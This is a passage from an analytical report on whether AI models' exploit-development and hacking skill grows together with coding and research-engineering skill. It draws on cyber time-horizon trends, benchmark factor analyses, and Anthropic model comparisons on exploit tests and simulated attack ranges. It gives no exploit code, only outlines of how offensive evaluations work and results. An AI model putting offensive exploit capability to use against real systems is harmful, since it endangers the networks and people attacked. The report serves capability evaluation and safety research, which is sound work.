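The choice of which decisions to test strongly affects the model's win rate. If one research decision in ten were a detour, and the model won 64% of those comparisons and 20% of the rest, it would make the better suggestion about 24% of the time. Such a model could give a stuck researcher a good second opinion, but it would be a poor replacement for the researcher.

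The improvement from 51% to 64% is still some of the best evidence that research judgement is getting better, because the models were tested on the same moments. However, the judge was also a Claude model and might favour suggestions that resemble its own. The test also covers only the next step in an investigation, such as which possible cause of a crash to check first, and not the choice of what to investigate, where Anthropic says large gaps remain.

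### How much faster AI research becomes

Even a model with no research judgement could speed up AI research a lot by doing the engineering. How much depends on the share of research time that engineering takes. Suppose engineering takes 80% of a project's time and AI makes it 52 times as fast, while everything else takes as long as before. The project becomes about 4.6 times as fast. If engineering takes only half of the time, the project becomes slightly less than twice as fast.

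These calculations assume that people can keep up with what the agents produce. At Anthropic, human review of code has already become a bottleneck. Many experiments also have to wait for processors, and even an agent that writes the code in a minute has to wait for the training run to finish.

Researchers' own estimates of the gain from AI vary widely. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees on its research teams, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. Cunningham and colleagues report that METR's survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

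People seem to be bad at estimating how much AI helps them. Anthropic expects the true gain among its staff to be somewhat less than fourfold, partly because METR's research on developer productivity has shown that developers can overestimate the benefit. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines an Anthropic risk report from February 2026, also says it is hard to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys.

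How much coding agents can help with machine-learning research matters because they could create a feedback loop. If better AI makes researchers more productive, they build better AI sooner, which makes them more productive again. Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists led by a METR researcher, asked whether this loop is now strong enough to keep accelerating progress without more people or computing power.

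They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's single score per model, which combines many benchmarks. The strength of the loop is the product of three quantities:

- **How much extra research effort improves algorithms.** The computing power needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen to about a third each year, while research inputs have roughly tripled. The economists therefore set this quantity at 1, so that 10% more effort eventually makes algorithms about 10% more efficient.
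- **How much better algorithms improve AI.** From past data, they estimate that a 10% gain in efficiency adds about 0.65 points to a model's ECI score.
- **How much better AI adds to research effort.** This is the percentage by which one more ECI point raises research productivity, and it is the hardest of the three to measure.

The loop sustains itself only if each extra ECI point leads to at least one more. Since a point requires roughly 15% better algorithms, a one-point improvement must make research about 15% more productive. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from reported productivity gains that each point has made research around 9% more productive since coding agents appeared.

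At 9%, one extra point leads to about 0.6 of a further point, which leads to about 0.34 of another, and so on, for a total of about 2.4 points including the original. AI progress would be noticeably faster, but the effect would fade without more researchers or computing power. At 15%, each point would produce another full point, and the effect would not fade.

The 9% return depends heavily on the same uncertain productivity reports. If AI gains 15 ECI points, a return of 9% per point would make researchers about 3.6 times as productive, which is near the figure from the Anthropic poll. If they became only twice as productive, the return would be less than 5% per point, and the loop would be much weaker.

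Cunningham and colleagues' assumption that research inputs triple each year is also uncertain. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used to run coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months. If total research effort is growing faster than the economists assume, without a matching improvement in algorithms, each unit of effort is achieving less, and the loop needs more than a 15% gain to sustain itself.

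They call the calculation "back-of-the-envelope" and do not claim that acceleration is impossible. They think the return has been rising recently and could pass the threshold soon. It could also fall if research comes to depend on something AI can't supply, and their candidates include judgement, data and processors for experiments. According to METR's review, AI could speed up research substantially before it can automate all of it.

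Much of the disagreement is about how often AI research needs good judgement. Anthropic argues that major new ideas are years apart, that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that Claude is good at this work. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the work at leading companies is open-ended and how much is improving a known metric. If Anthropic is right, the rejected papers matter less than they seem to, because a company could make rapid progress with agents that can't write a good paper.

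Anthropic has a commercial interest in this view, but it also knows far more than outsiders about how its models are made. Its argument is weaker for decisions to commit a large share of a company's processors to one approach. People still make those decisions at both companies, and a wrong choice wastes much more computing power than a failed experiment on a small model.

Cunningham and colleagues also describe a narrower acceleration, in which AI might improve very quickly at tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as optimising algorithms, parts of mathematics and coding in general, while its other abilities grow more slowly. They don't discuss hacking, but exploits are also easy to check, so exploit development could accelerate too, even while people still choose the research questions.

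## Whether cyber and software scores rise together

If coding skill is what limits both hacking and research engineering, models should improve at hacking about as fast as at ordinary software work. Time horizons can be used to compare the two rates, but they measure research engineering only indirectly, through software tasks, and don't measure research judgement.

### How fast each time horizon grows

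In February 2026, the AI Security Institute estimated that the cyber time horizon of frontier models, at 80% success, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. It also applied the 80% threshold to METR's results on software tasks and got a doubling time of 4.2 months.

Lyptus Research, an AI safety research group, tested AI models on 291 hacking tasks. It found that the length of tasks models could complete with 50% success doubled every 5.7 months for models released since 2024, as Clark reported in *Import AI 452* (2026).

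A horizon that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of 2^(12/*d*) in a year:

| Tasks | Source of the estimate | Success rate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | AI Security Institute | 80% | 4.7 months | About 5.9-fold |
| Software | AI Security Institute, from METR's results | 80% | 4.2 months | About 7.2-fold |
| Hacking | Lyptus Research | 50% | 5.7 months | About 4.3-fold |

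At 80% success, the two rates are close. When the institute left out one model at a time, its cyber estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, a range that includes the software figure. If both trends continued for two years from the same starting point, the software horizon would be only about 1.5 times as long as the cyber horizon.

The match is worse at 50% success. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, gives a doubling time of 89 days for software since 2024, or about 17-fold growth in a year. METR later corrected its method and cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, far too little to bring 17-fold growth down to Lyptus's 4.3-fold. METR and Lyptus used different tasks and different sets of models, which may explain some of the gap.

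Estimates of the doubling time for hacking alone also depend heavily on the period measured. Lyptus found a doubling time of 9.8 months when measuring from 2019. The AI Security Institute estimated 8 months in November 2025, equivalent to 2.8-fold growth in a year, and 4.7 months in February 2026.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even the faster trend. The institute could not tell whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a new trend. By December 2026, it called progress since April "striking" and saw no sign of a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* (2026). Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models had just solved the institute's newest cyber range in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. These results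 support faster growth but are not enough to calculate a doubling time.

The institute's time-horizon tasks had become too easy for precise measurement of the newest models. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did so on five. A model that always succeeds has a horizon longer than the longest task, but the test can't measure how much longer.

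The institute limits each task to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare old and new models. This limit probably holds newer models back more, because they gain the most from extra tokens. If so, hacking ability has been growing faster than the 4.7-month figure suggests.

### How far hacking lags behind software

Opus 4.6 has a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours on METR's software tasks and 3.2 hours on Lyptus's hacking tasks. The software horizon is 3.75 times as long, or about 1.9 doublings. Taken literally, this gap would put the model's hacking about 8 months behind its programming if time horizons double every 4.2 months, or 11 months behind if they double every 5.7 months.

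The token limit could explain most of the lag. Lyptus gave each model two million tokens per task. Raising the limit to ten million increased GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. If Opus 4.6 gained by the same factor, its hacking horizon would be about 10.8 hours, and the lag would shrink to less than a month.

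This calculation is rough because it applies one model's gain to another, and Opus 4.6 might also do better on METR's tasks with a higher token limit. But it shows that the choice of token limit can change a model's hacking horizon by nearly as much as the gap between hacking and software horizons.

The estimates of human time matter just as much. The Lyptus study grew out of Peters's *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (2025), which found a horizon of 6 minutes for the best models of June 2025. Opus 4.6, released about eight months later, had a horizon 32 times as long in the Lyptus study. That is five doublings, which would take more than two years at the rate Lyptus found, so most of the increase must come from changes in the test.

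Peters relied heavily on AI to estimate how long his tasks would take people, and all of his longer tasks came from capture-the-flag competitions. He later said that using competition times, which were for the first team to solve each problem, might help explain why his horizons were so much shorter than METR's. The fastest of many teams is usually much faster than a typical professional, so a task that would take the professional an hour might count as a ten-minute task. Lyptus had ten security professionals help calibrate its estimates.

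These problems affect growth rates less than levels. If every human completion time were half what it should be, every model's time horizon would be halved too, but the doubling time would stay the same. Similar growth at 80% success is therefore better evidence than the 8-to-11-month lag, though it doesn't show why the two grew together.

Some of the similarity may also come from the choice of tasks. One of Lyptus's seven benchmarks is NL2Bash, in which a model turns plain-language instructions into shell commands. Epoch AI notes that security work often uses such commands, but so does ordinary programming. A model that improved only at programming would still do better on this part of the hacking test.

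### One general ability or many

A more direct approach is to check whether models that do well on one test also do well on others. Statisticians look for a common factor, a single quantity that explains why scores on many tests rise and fall together.

Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank the same models, using rank correlation, which is 1 if two benchmarks put the models in the same order and around 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The median correlation across all pairs of benchmarks was 0.73. A single common factor could produce a figure like this. If every benchmark had a correlation of 0.85 with general ability, and the benchmarks had nothing else in common, any two would have a correlation of 0.85 × 0.85, or about 0.72.

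The type of test made little difference. The median correlation was 0.79 between tests in the same category and 0.68 between tests in different categories. Epoch AI's categories were maths, coding, reasoning and "other", with no separate category for security. The figures therefore suggest that coding ability is correlated with many other abilities, but they don't show how strongly it is correlated with hacking ability.

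In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI used principal component analysis to look for common patterns in models' test scores. This method finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models, then another that captures the most of the remaining variation, and so on.

The largest component captured about half of the variation. Its largest weights were all positive and similar in size, including 0.23 for the software test SWE-bench Verified and 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. A model with a high score on this component is good at most things. The rest of the variation was mostly indistinguishable from noise.

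Epoch AI offers two readings of the general component. On the "deep" reading, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer can only raise or lower performance on all of them together. On the "contingent" reading, models have many abilities that each take separate work to improve, and these rise together because customers want all of them and developers pay to improve them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same under either reading.

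If the deep reading is right, any model good enough to do AI research would also be good at hacking, so the inseparability claim would be true. The contingent reading extends the rival explanation to every ability. If it is right, a developer that stopped paying for security training would get a model that fell behind only at hacking.

AI history has examples of both narrow and general skill. DeepMind's AlphaGo played the board game Go better than any human but could do nothing else. Early large language models were trained only to predict the next word of ordinary web text, yet they beat specialised systems at many language tasks.

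The next-largest component is some evidence for the contingent reading. It has positive weights for tests in which a model operates a computer, works in a simulated company or plays the factory-building game Factorio, and negative weights for some vision tests and very hard maths. Epoch AI calls it "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models. The five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI.

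This pattern fits Anthropic's focus on coding agents. Claude became very good at agent work without becoming exceptional at advanced maths, so improvement in one area doesn't always carry over fully to another. Epoch AI considers this weak evidence because the component was only borderline significant. It finds stronger evidence in developers' heavy spending on practice tasks for particular industries, which would be less necessary if one ability determined performance on every task. Training on those tasks might also improve models at other work, though.

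The data also fit a middle position, in which maths and vision could be largely separate from agent work, while hacking and research engineering both depend on the same ability to use tools over a long task. If so, developers could make a model that was good at programming and poor at maths, but would find it much harder to separate programming from hacking. This remains a guess, because the tests that define Claudiness don't include a hacking benchmark.

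Epoch AI suggests testing the two readings with a benchmark of an unusual skill that no developer has trained for. If scores on it still followed general ability, that would support the deep reading. But outsiders don't know what models have been trained on, so they can't be sure which skills qualify. Hacking would be a poor choice because at least OpenAI has trained models on it directly.

### How many factors researchers find

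Other researchers who have run similar analyses disagree about how many abilities lie behind the scores. Zhu (2026) reports in *One Capability or Many?* that Ilić and Gignac found one general factor in 591 models, Burnell and colleagues found three in 29 models, and Maimon and colleagues found eight in 60. The number of factors depends on the data and on the rule for deciding when a factor is large enough to count.

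Zhu's own study shows that two reasonable methods can lead to different conclusions. He took scores on 12 benchmarks from a public leaderboard in July 2026, using the 96 entries that had scores on all 12. Each entry was one model at one effort setting, so some models appeared more than once. He kept a factor only if it was larger than the factors found in random data, and only one met that test.

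Zhu then tried to predict each benchmark's scores from the other 11. For four benchmarks of professional and agent work, a simple average of the other scores explained about 77% of the variation, and three factors explained about 81%. The improvement was small but, according to his statistical test, unlikely to be due to chance. When he used a different family of prediction methods, the simple average did better than the three factors, though those methods were less accurate overall.

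So one number captures most of the differences between AI models but probably misses a little. The missing part matters here because a developer could make a model unusually good or bad at hacking without changing its average score much. Zhu's benchmarks include a test of command-line work but no dedicated security test.

*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 4,000 models' answers to individual questions on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked models that anyone can download. It compared six possible structures by how well each predicted held-back answers. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a single general factor scored 0.90, and a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark scored 0.95.

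A structure with no general factor also scored 0.95, but it explained less well why results on different benchmarks are correlated. The best description therefore had both a general ability and skills specific to each test. Hardy and colleagues also found that larger models could do better on one benchmark but worse on another, which is hard to explain with a single ability. However, many of the models tested were modified copies of one another, and most were much weaker than the frontier models that can hack well.

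Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, likewise found one general factor across 10 benchmarks in 156 models. They then adapted three psychological tests of abstract reasoning, working memory and mental flexibility. Scores on these tests correlated with scores on the usual benchmarks, but the tests also seemed to measure something else. Models can therefore have particular weaknesses despite a strong general factor, and a new test may not correlate closely with the factor found in ordinary benchmarks.

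### Why progress over time makes correlations look stronger

Scores on almost every test rise from one year's models to the next. Epoch AI warns that this alone produces high correlations when a benchmark covers a long period. METR's time-horizon data run from GPT-2 in 2019 to Opus 4.5 in 2025, and nearly any test, even one unrelated to software, would rank those two models in the same order.

A partial correlation estimates how closely two scores go together among models of the same age. Let *a* be the correlation between hacking and coding scores, *b* the correlation between hacking scores and release date, and *c* the correlation between coding scores and release date. Then:

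partial correlation = (*a* − *b* × *c*) / √((1 − *b*²) × (1 − *c*²))

Suppose all three correlations are 0.9. The top of the formula is 0.9 − 0.81 = 0.09 and the bottom is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, so the partial correlation is about 0.47. Hacking and coding scores are still correlated among models of the same age, but the correlation is only about half the original 0.9.

If *a* were 0.81 instead, the partial correlation would be zero. Hacking and coding scores would then correlate more strongly than Epoch AI's median of 0.73, but only because both improve over time. Once you knew a model's release date, its coding score would not help you predict its hacking score.

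In real data, the effect appears large but less extreme. In Zhu's study, release date explained about half of the variation in the general factor, and the average correlation between benchmarks was 0.79. If each benchmark followed release date as closely as the general factor does, controlling for release date would lower the average correlation to about 0.6.

When Zhu repeated his analysis with every score adjusted for release date, the general factor's share of the variation that benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The uncertainty range included no fall at all, though the drop was larger, at 24 percentage points, when he counted each model only once. Zhu also describes an earlier study by Kearns, in which adjusting for model size instead of release date lowered the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48.

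Adjusting for date can also remove too much. Newer models are better partly because they are better at coding. If that improvement also made them better at hacking, coding and hacking scores would rise together because of a shared skill, and the adjustment would discard much of that growth. A low partial correlation between the two scores would therefore be only weak evidence against a shared skill.

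A high partial correlation wouldn't settle the matter either. Some companies have more money and computing power than others, and they may use them to train for both coding and hacking. Their models would then be better at both than other models released in the same month, even if the two skills were separate.

Models of the same age can differ a lot in hacking ability. Meta released Muse Spark in the same week of April 2026 that Anthropic gave partners access to Mythos Preview. On CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of complete attacks, Mythos Preview succeeded in 29.2% of runs and Muse Spark in none, according to results Epoch AI collected. Whether this supports a shared skill depends on how far apart the two models were in coding. An equally large coding gap could explain the difference in hacking, but if the models were close in coding, security training or some other ability must account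 for it.

### The index of hacking ability

Epoch AI's Cyber-ECI is the closest thing to a common factor for hacking. It combines about fifteen security benchmarks into one score per model, and most of the benchmarks test how well a model develops exploits. Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the scores since early 2025 and measured how many months ahead of that line each new model was.

By this measure, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead (90% interval 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). The intervals overlap, but Epoch AI considers Mythos Preview much better at developing exploits. Most of its lead came from a few tests that were still hard enough to separate the best models, including ExploitGym, ExploitBench and the AI Security Institute's cyber ranges.

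The index combines results that aren't directly comparable. Many come from the developers' own reports, and some tests count a success if any of several attempts works, while others allow only one. Epoch AI also had to estimate the highest possible score. ExploitGym's makers think that only 60% to 70% of its 898 flaws allow a full exploit, so Epoch AI assumed 65%. Mythos Preview's 157 successes then count as about 27% instead of 17%. Epoch AI checked that its results did not depend much on this choice.

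The Cyber-ECI also shares some data with the time-horizon studies. It includes scores from the AI Security Institute's capture-the-flag tasks and from two of the benchmarks that Lyptus ran. Its finding that hacking ability jumped in 2026 is therefore not fully independent of the institute's finding that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded the earlier trend.

In spring 2026, people disagreed about whether Mythos Preview was better than GPT-5.5, partly because they were discussing two different versions of Mythos Preview. One was an early checkpoint, a copy of the model that Anthropic saved during development. The other was the April version, which Anthropic gave to the companies in Project Glasswing. Epoch AI found that the early version was very close to GPT-5.5 at hacking and that the April version was much stronger.

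Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that, as of early May, Mythos Preview had completed the institute's 32-step range in 3 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10. Later that month, the institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

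The institute concluded that a model's hacking ability can change noticeably in later versions without a new release. The two versions of Mythos Preview would be a good test of the shared-skill claim because they come from the same developer and are nearly the same age. If coding improved as much as hacking between them, a shared skill would be more plausible. If only hacking improved, the cause would more likely be training on security tasks. Epoch AI's and the institute's published comparisons cover only hacking.

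Better code reading may account for part of the improvement. The security company XBOW found that Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer vulnerabilities than Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when the models could also read the source code, The Decoder reports. Better coding skill would produce this larger reduction, but so would training on finding flaws in source code.

The general Epoch Capabilities Index could help decide between these explanations. If Mythos Preview were also about 7 months ahead of the general trend, a broad improvement would be enough to explain its hacking. If it were on the general trend, something specific to security would have to explain most of the jump. Epoch AI's June analysis doesn't give Mythos Preview's position on the general index.

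METR's software tasks are a partial substitute. When the AI Security Institute added Mythos Preview to METR's results, the doubling time shortened only from 4.2 months to 4. The model was far ahead of the institute's cyber trend but seems to have been only somewhat ahead of the software trend, which suggests that hacking improved more than software work did.

However, METR's tasks could not reliably measure 50% horizons longer than 16 hours. It reported Mythos Preview's as at least that long, so a larger jump in software ability might not have shown up. Mythos Preview also sped up training code 52-fold in an Anthropic test, which suggests that research engineering advanced quickly too. And because the Cyber-ECI interval starts at 3 months, even a modest lead on the general index might account for the whole cyber lead, with no contribution from security training.

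## Models trained or filtered to have one ability without the other

A developer could measure what security training adds by training two versions of a model, one with security tasks and one without, and testing both. Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, provides roughly the second half of that comparison. Anthropic says in the model's *System Card* (2026), which reports its test results, that it "did not deliberately train" the model on cybersecurity tasks. It thinks any hacking skill the model shows probably comes from general improvement.

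Anthropic also rates Opus 5 as comparable at AI research to Mythos 5, which was the company's most capable model when it came out in June. If a model that is good at AI research must also be good at hacking, Opus 5 should hack nearly as well as Mythos 5. It does on some tests but falls well short on others.

### How alike the two models are as researchers

Anthropic gives its models a set of research engineering tasks, and it published these results for both models:

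| Task | Measure | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up code for AI chips | Best speed-up | 431 times | 449 times |
| Speeding up model-training code | Average speed-up | 70 times | 69 times |
| The same, starting from optimised code | Average speed-up | 8 times | 14 times |
| Training a simulated four-legged robot | Highest score | 29.6 | 31.3 |
| Forecasting from past data | Error (lower is better) | 4.5 | 5.7 |
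| Writing a compiler | Share of hard tests passed | 85% | 81% |

Opus 5 did better on three tasks and worse on three, though the difference on the ordinary training-code task is tiny. The models are also close in everyday programming. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult software repairs, Opus 5 scored 79.2%. Fable 5, which is Mythos 5 with extra filters on user requests, scored 80%. On ProgramBench, where a model rebuilds a program from its compiled version and documentation, Opus 5 and Mythos 5 both passed 93% of the tests after five rounds. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, Opus 5 scored 162.1 and Mythos 5 scored 161.3, a difference well within the margin of error.

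This evidence covers only research engineering. Anthropic says AI mostly helps its staff carry out engineering work, not make research judgements, and that Opus 5 isn't close to replacing its researchers. Comparing the two models can therefore show whether hacking ability tracks coding and research engineering ability, but not whether it tracks research judgement.

### How the exploit tests work

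ExploitBench divides exploit development into 16 abilities in five tiers. On the lowest tiers, the model only has to reach the faulty code and reproduce a crash. On higher tiers, it has to read and write memory it shouldn't have access to, escape the sandbox of Chrome's V8 engine, and finally run its own code. The scoring programs repeat each exploit with memory arranged differently, so a model can't pass by reusing an address that worked once.

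Anthropic ran each model on each of the 41 flaws five times in each of two setups, for a total of 410 runs per model. In one setup, the model worked until it stopped on its own. In the other, the test program prompted it to keep trying if it stopped early. The results below count successful runs, so they aren't comparable with the 21 of 41 flaws that Mythos Preview exploited in May.

The version of ExploitGym that Anthropic used in July has 869 flaws: 502 in ordinary open-source programs, 181 in V8 and 186 in the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code and an input that triggers the flaw, and it has to run unauthorised code and retrieve a secret string. A model sometimes gets in through a different flaw from the one it was given, so a judge reads the record of the attempt and decides whether the success counts. In Anthropic's runs, each model judged its own attempts, which makes comparisons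 between models less reliable.

Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test differs from both because the model has to find the flaw as well as exploit it. The July version uses about 830 entry points from 228 open-source projects. The model gets no hints. The five grades still range from a basic crash to full control of the program.

Anthropic also used the Firefox test it had run on Mythos Preview, now with 250 attempts, and nine challenges from Irregular's CyScenarioBench, which simulates multi-stage attacks. The networks in these challenges include simulated employees and monitoring that responds to the attacker.

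| Test | What it measures | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, any score | Finding a flaw | 79.4% of targets | 80% of targets | 0.99 |
| OSS-Fuzz, full control | Finding and fully exploiting a flaw | 4 targets | 13 targets | 0.31 |
| ExploitBench, running own code | Exploiting a known flaw | 99 of 410 runs | 132 of 410 runs | 0.75 |
| Firefox, full exploit | Exploiting a known flaw | 131 of 250 runs | 221 of 250 runs | 0.59 |
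| CyScenarioBench | Carrying out a staged attack | 33.7% | 47.0% | 0.72 |

In Anthropic's chart of ExploitGym results, Opus 5 came close to Mythos 5 when both had two hours per flaw. The AI commentator Mowshowitz points out in *Claude Opus 5* that Opus 5 fell behind with six hours.

Anthropic concludes that Opus 5 is almost as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but clearly worse at exploiting them. The Firefox result strongly supports the claim about exploitation, because a difference of 90 exploits in 250 attempts is far too large to be luck. The OSS-Fuzz ratio of 0.31 looks like the largest gap, but it is weaker evidence because it depends on only 17 successes. If the models were equally good, a split as uneven as 4 and 13 would still occur about 5% of the time.

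The evidence that they find flaws equally well is weaker. Mythos Preview had scored 76.7% on what appears to be the same OSS-Fuzz measure, so three models are within four percentage points of one another. The models may have exhausted the easier targets, in which case the test can no longer distinguish between good flaw-finders. Epoch AI explains that in the spring, near-maximum benchmark scores similarly hid how far Mythos Preview was ahead of GPT-5.5 at exploit development.

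The Firefox test starts by giving the model a set of crashes that Opus 4.6 had already found, so partial progress means reaching an early stage of exploitation, not discovering a flaw. Anthropic also cites the test as evidence of how well models find flaws, because Opus 5 made at least partial progress in 87.2% of attempts and Mythos 5 in 90%.

### Opus 5 on the simulated networks

The UK's AI Security Institute tested early versions of Opus 5 on three cyber ranges, with 100 million tokens per attempt. It judged Opus 5, Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview to be similarly capable of attacking a small, weakly protected company network once they had access to it.

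Opus 5 completed the 32-step range, The Last Ones, in 8 of 10 attempts. A newer range, Doing Life, is similar but has basic defences. Every machine runs antivirus software, outdated protocols are turned off, and machines sign their messages so that an intruder can't alter them in transit. No model had completed it at the time. Opus 5 reached step 22 of 23 in its best attempt, one step further than either Mythos model had, but it completed fewer steps on average than they did.

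Opus 5 didn't complete Cooling Tower, the industrial range. On average, it got further than Mythos 5 but not as far as Mythos Preview, which is still the only model to have completed the range.

These results are consistent with the exploit tests, because the institute builds its ranges around common weaknesses such as old software, configuration mistakes and reused passwords. An attacker can get through them without developing a difficult exploit. Opus 5 seems to match Mythos 5 at the parts of hacking that resemble system administration and long, methodical debugging. It lags at turning a memory error into control of a program, which is the part of hacking that has least in common with research engineering.

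CyScenarioBench fits this account less well. It tests how well a model can plan a whole attack, and Opus 5 completed only about 72% as much of it as Mythos 5 did. But the benchmark has only nine challenges, so one or two that happened to suit Mythos 5 could explain much of the difference.

### Whether the missing training explains the gap

SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs, but Falls Short* reports that Anthropic presents the gap between the two models as a deliberate result of not training Opus 5 on offensive tasks. This would show that developers can hold back a model's exploit development skill while its research engineering skill advances, but only if Mythos 5 did receive such training, and Anthropic's statements give little support for that.

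Carlini and colleagues said that Anthropic hadn't explicitly trained Mythos Preview to have its hacking abilities. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes the training data only as a mix of public web pages, public and private datasets, and material generated by other models, which leaves unclear whether it included security tasks. If Anthropic didn't explicitly train Mythos 5 to hack either, then neither model in the comparison had deliberate cyber training, and something else must explain why one is better at exploits.

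A difference in general ability is the obvious candidate explanation, despite the similar benchmark scores. Anthropic sells Opus 5 as a cheaper alternative to Fable 5, which suggests a smaller model. Anthropic also reports that Opus 5 got stuck repeatedly checking its own work, a weakness that could matter for exploits. This happened in both Opus 5 runs of a small experiment that gave each model 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins that would bind to one molecule but not to a near-identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. One Opus 5 run delivered 17 after giving up on part of the goal, and the other delivered none.

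Writing an exploit is also a long project with many chances to get stuck. Opus 5 kept pace with Mythos 5 on ExploitGym for two hours and fell behind at six, as expected from a model with this weakness. If a general weakness on long tasks explains the gap, missing security training may have little to do with it. But three runs of a biology task are weak evidence, and Opus 5 had no such trouble on The Last Ones, which is also long.

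A comparison between Opus 5 and its predecessor tells us more. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic had also withheld cyber training from Claude Opus 4.8, released on 28 May, eight weeks before Opus 5. Both models therefore come from the same product line and, by Anthropic's account, neither had deliberate cyber training:

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (software repairs) | 69.2% | 79.2% |
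| CyScenarioBench (staged attacks) | 24.4% | 33.7% |
| Firefox, full exploit | 22 of 250 runs | 131 of 250 runs |
| ExploitBench, running own code | 2 of 410 runs | 99 of 410 runs |

Exploit development went from rare to common in two months without any deliberate effort to improve it. As with Mythos Preview, a moderate improvement in each step of a long task could be enough to cause this change. The change is the best evidence so far for the by-product account, because the model's maker says it was trying not to produce the ability.

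Still, "deliberately" does not rule out security training that nobody intended. Part of Opus 5's training data came from other models. If one of those was a Mythos model, some of its skill at exploits could have passed to Opus 5 through ordinary programming examples. The training data may also have included information about some of the flaws in the Firefox test, since it runs to May 2026 and Mozilla had published its fixes by then.

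The figures for finding flaws are less clear. Anthropic says Opus 4.8 scored above zero on 38.5% of OSS-Fuzz targets, which would make Opus 5's 79.4% slightly more than double. Epoch AI had earlier given 61.5% for Opus 4.8 on what appears to be the same test. The two figures add up to 100%, so one of them may be the share of targets on which the model failed. If 61.5% is the correct success rate, flaw-finding improved much less than exploitation did, as it had with Mythos Preview.

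On the "contingent" reading of benchmark scores, a model without security training should fall behind only at hacking. Opus 5, which didn't get that training, fell behind at one kind of hacking, exploit development, but was still far ahead of any Claude model from before Mythos Preview. Withholding the training may have slowed the growth of this skill, but it clearly didn't prevent it.

### Opus 4.7 and the attempt to reduce hacking skill

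Anthropic tried to reduce Claude Opus 4.7's hacking skill during training while its coding improved. This went further than withholding training in hacking.

The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% of the AI Security Institute's hardest, expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Opus 4.7. The difference between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview is within the margin of error, and the slightly larger difference between GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7 could easily be too.

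Opus 4.7 scored 20 percentage points lower than Mythos Preview on these hacking tasks. But on Anthropic's training-code task, it achieved an average speed-up of about 51 times, almost the same as the 52 times Anthropic had reported for Mythos Preview. These scores suggest that one model can be much worse than another at hacking while matching it at one kind of research engineering.

But the training-code task is only one measure, and the two models weren't equal overall. On Anthropic's capability index, Opus 4.7 was on the long-term trend for the company's models and Mythos Preview was above it. A generally weaker model would have done worse on expert hacking tasks anyway. To find out what the attempted reduction achieved, Anthropic would have to compare Opus 4.7 with a version trained without it.

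Opus 4.7 still had a lot of hacking ability after the attempt to reduce it. It solved nearly half of the expert tasks, about as many as a recent OpenAI model. Cheng and colleagues had also tested Anthropic's models on 12 smart contracts, and only Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview exploited the Truebit contract. An attacker who can solve half of a set of expert tasks is still dangerous, so a reduction of this size would help only if it kept the model below some important level of ability.

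### Later models

In its system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says Mythos 5.1 was substantially better than Opus 5 on almost all of its hacking tests. If anything, the gap had grown. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September. According to its *System Card* (2026), Opus 5.5 matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on every hacking test Anthropic reported, and its AI research abilities were at or slightly above Mythos 5.1's.

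The Opus line was clearly behind at exploits in July and had caught up by late September, about three and a half months after Mythos 5 came out. The implications depend on how Anthropic trained Opus 5.5. Anthropic stated in the summary of the Opus 5 card that it hadn't trained the model specifically for cyber tasks, but the Opus 5.5 summary doesn't include this statement. If the policy continued, general improvement closed the whole gap in a few months, and withholding security training delays exploit ability only briefly. If Anthropic dropped the policy, the security training itself may have closed the gap, and the July difference would be better evidence that a model can have one ability without the other.

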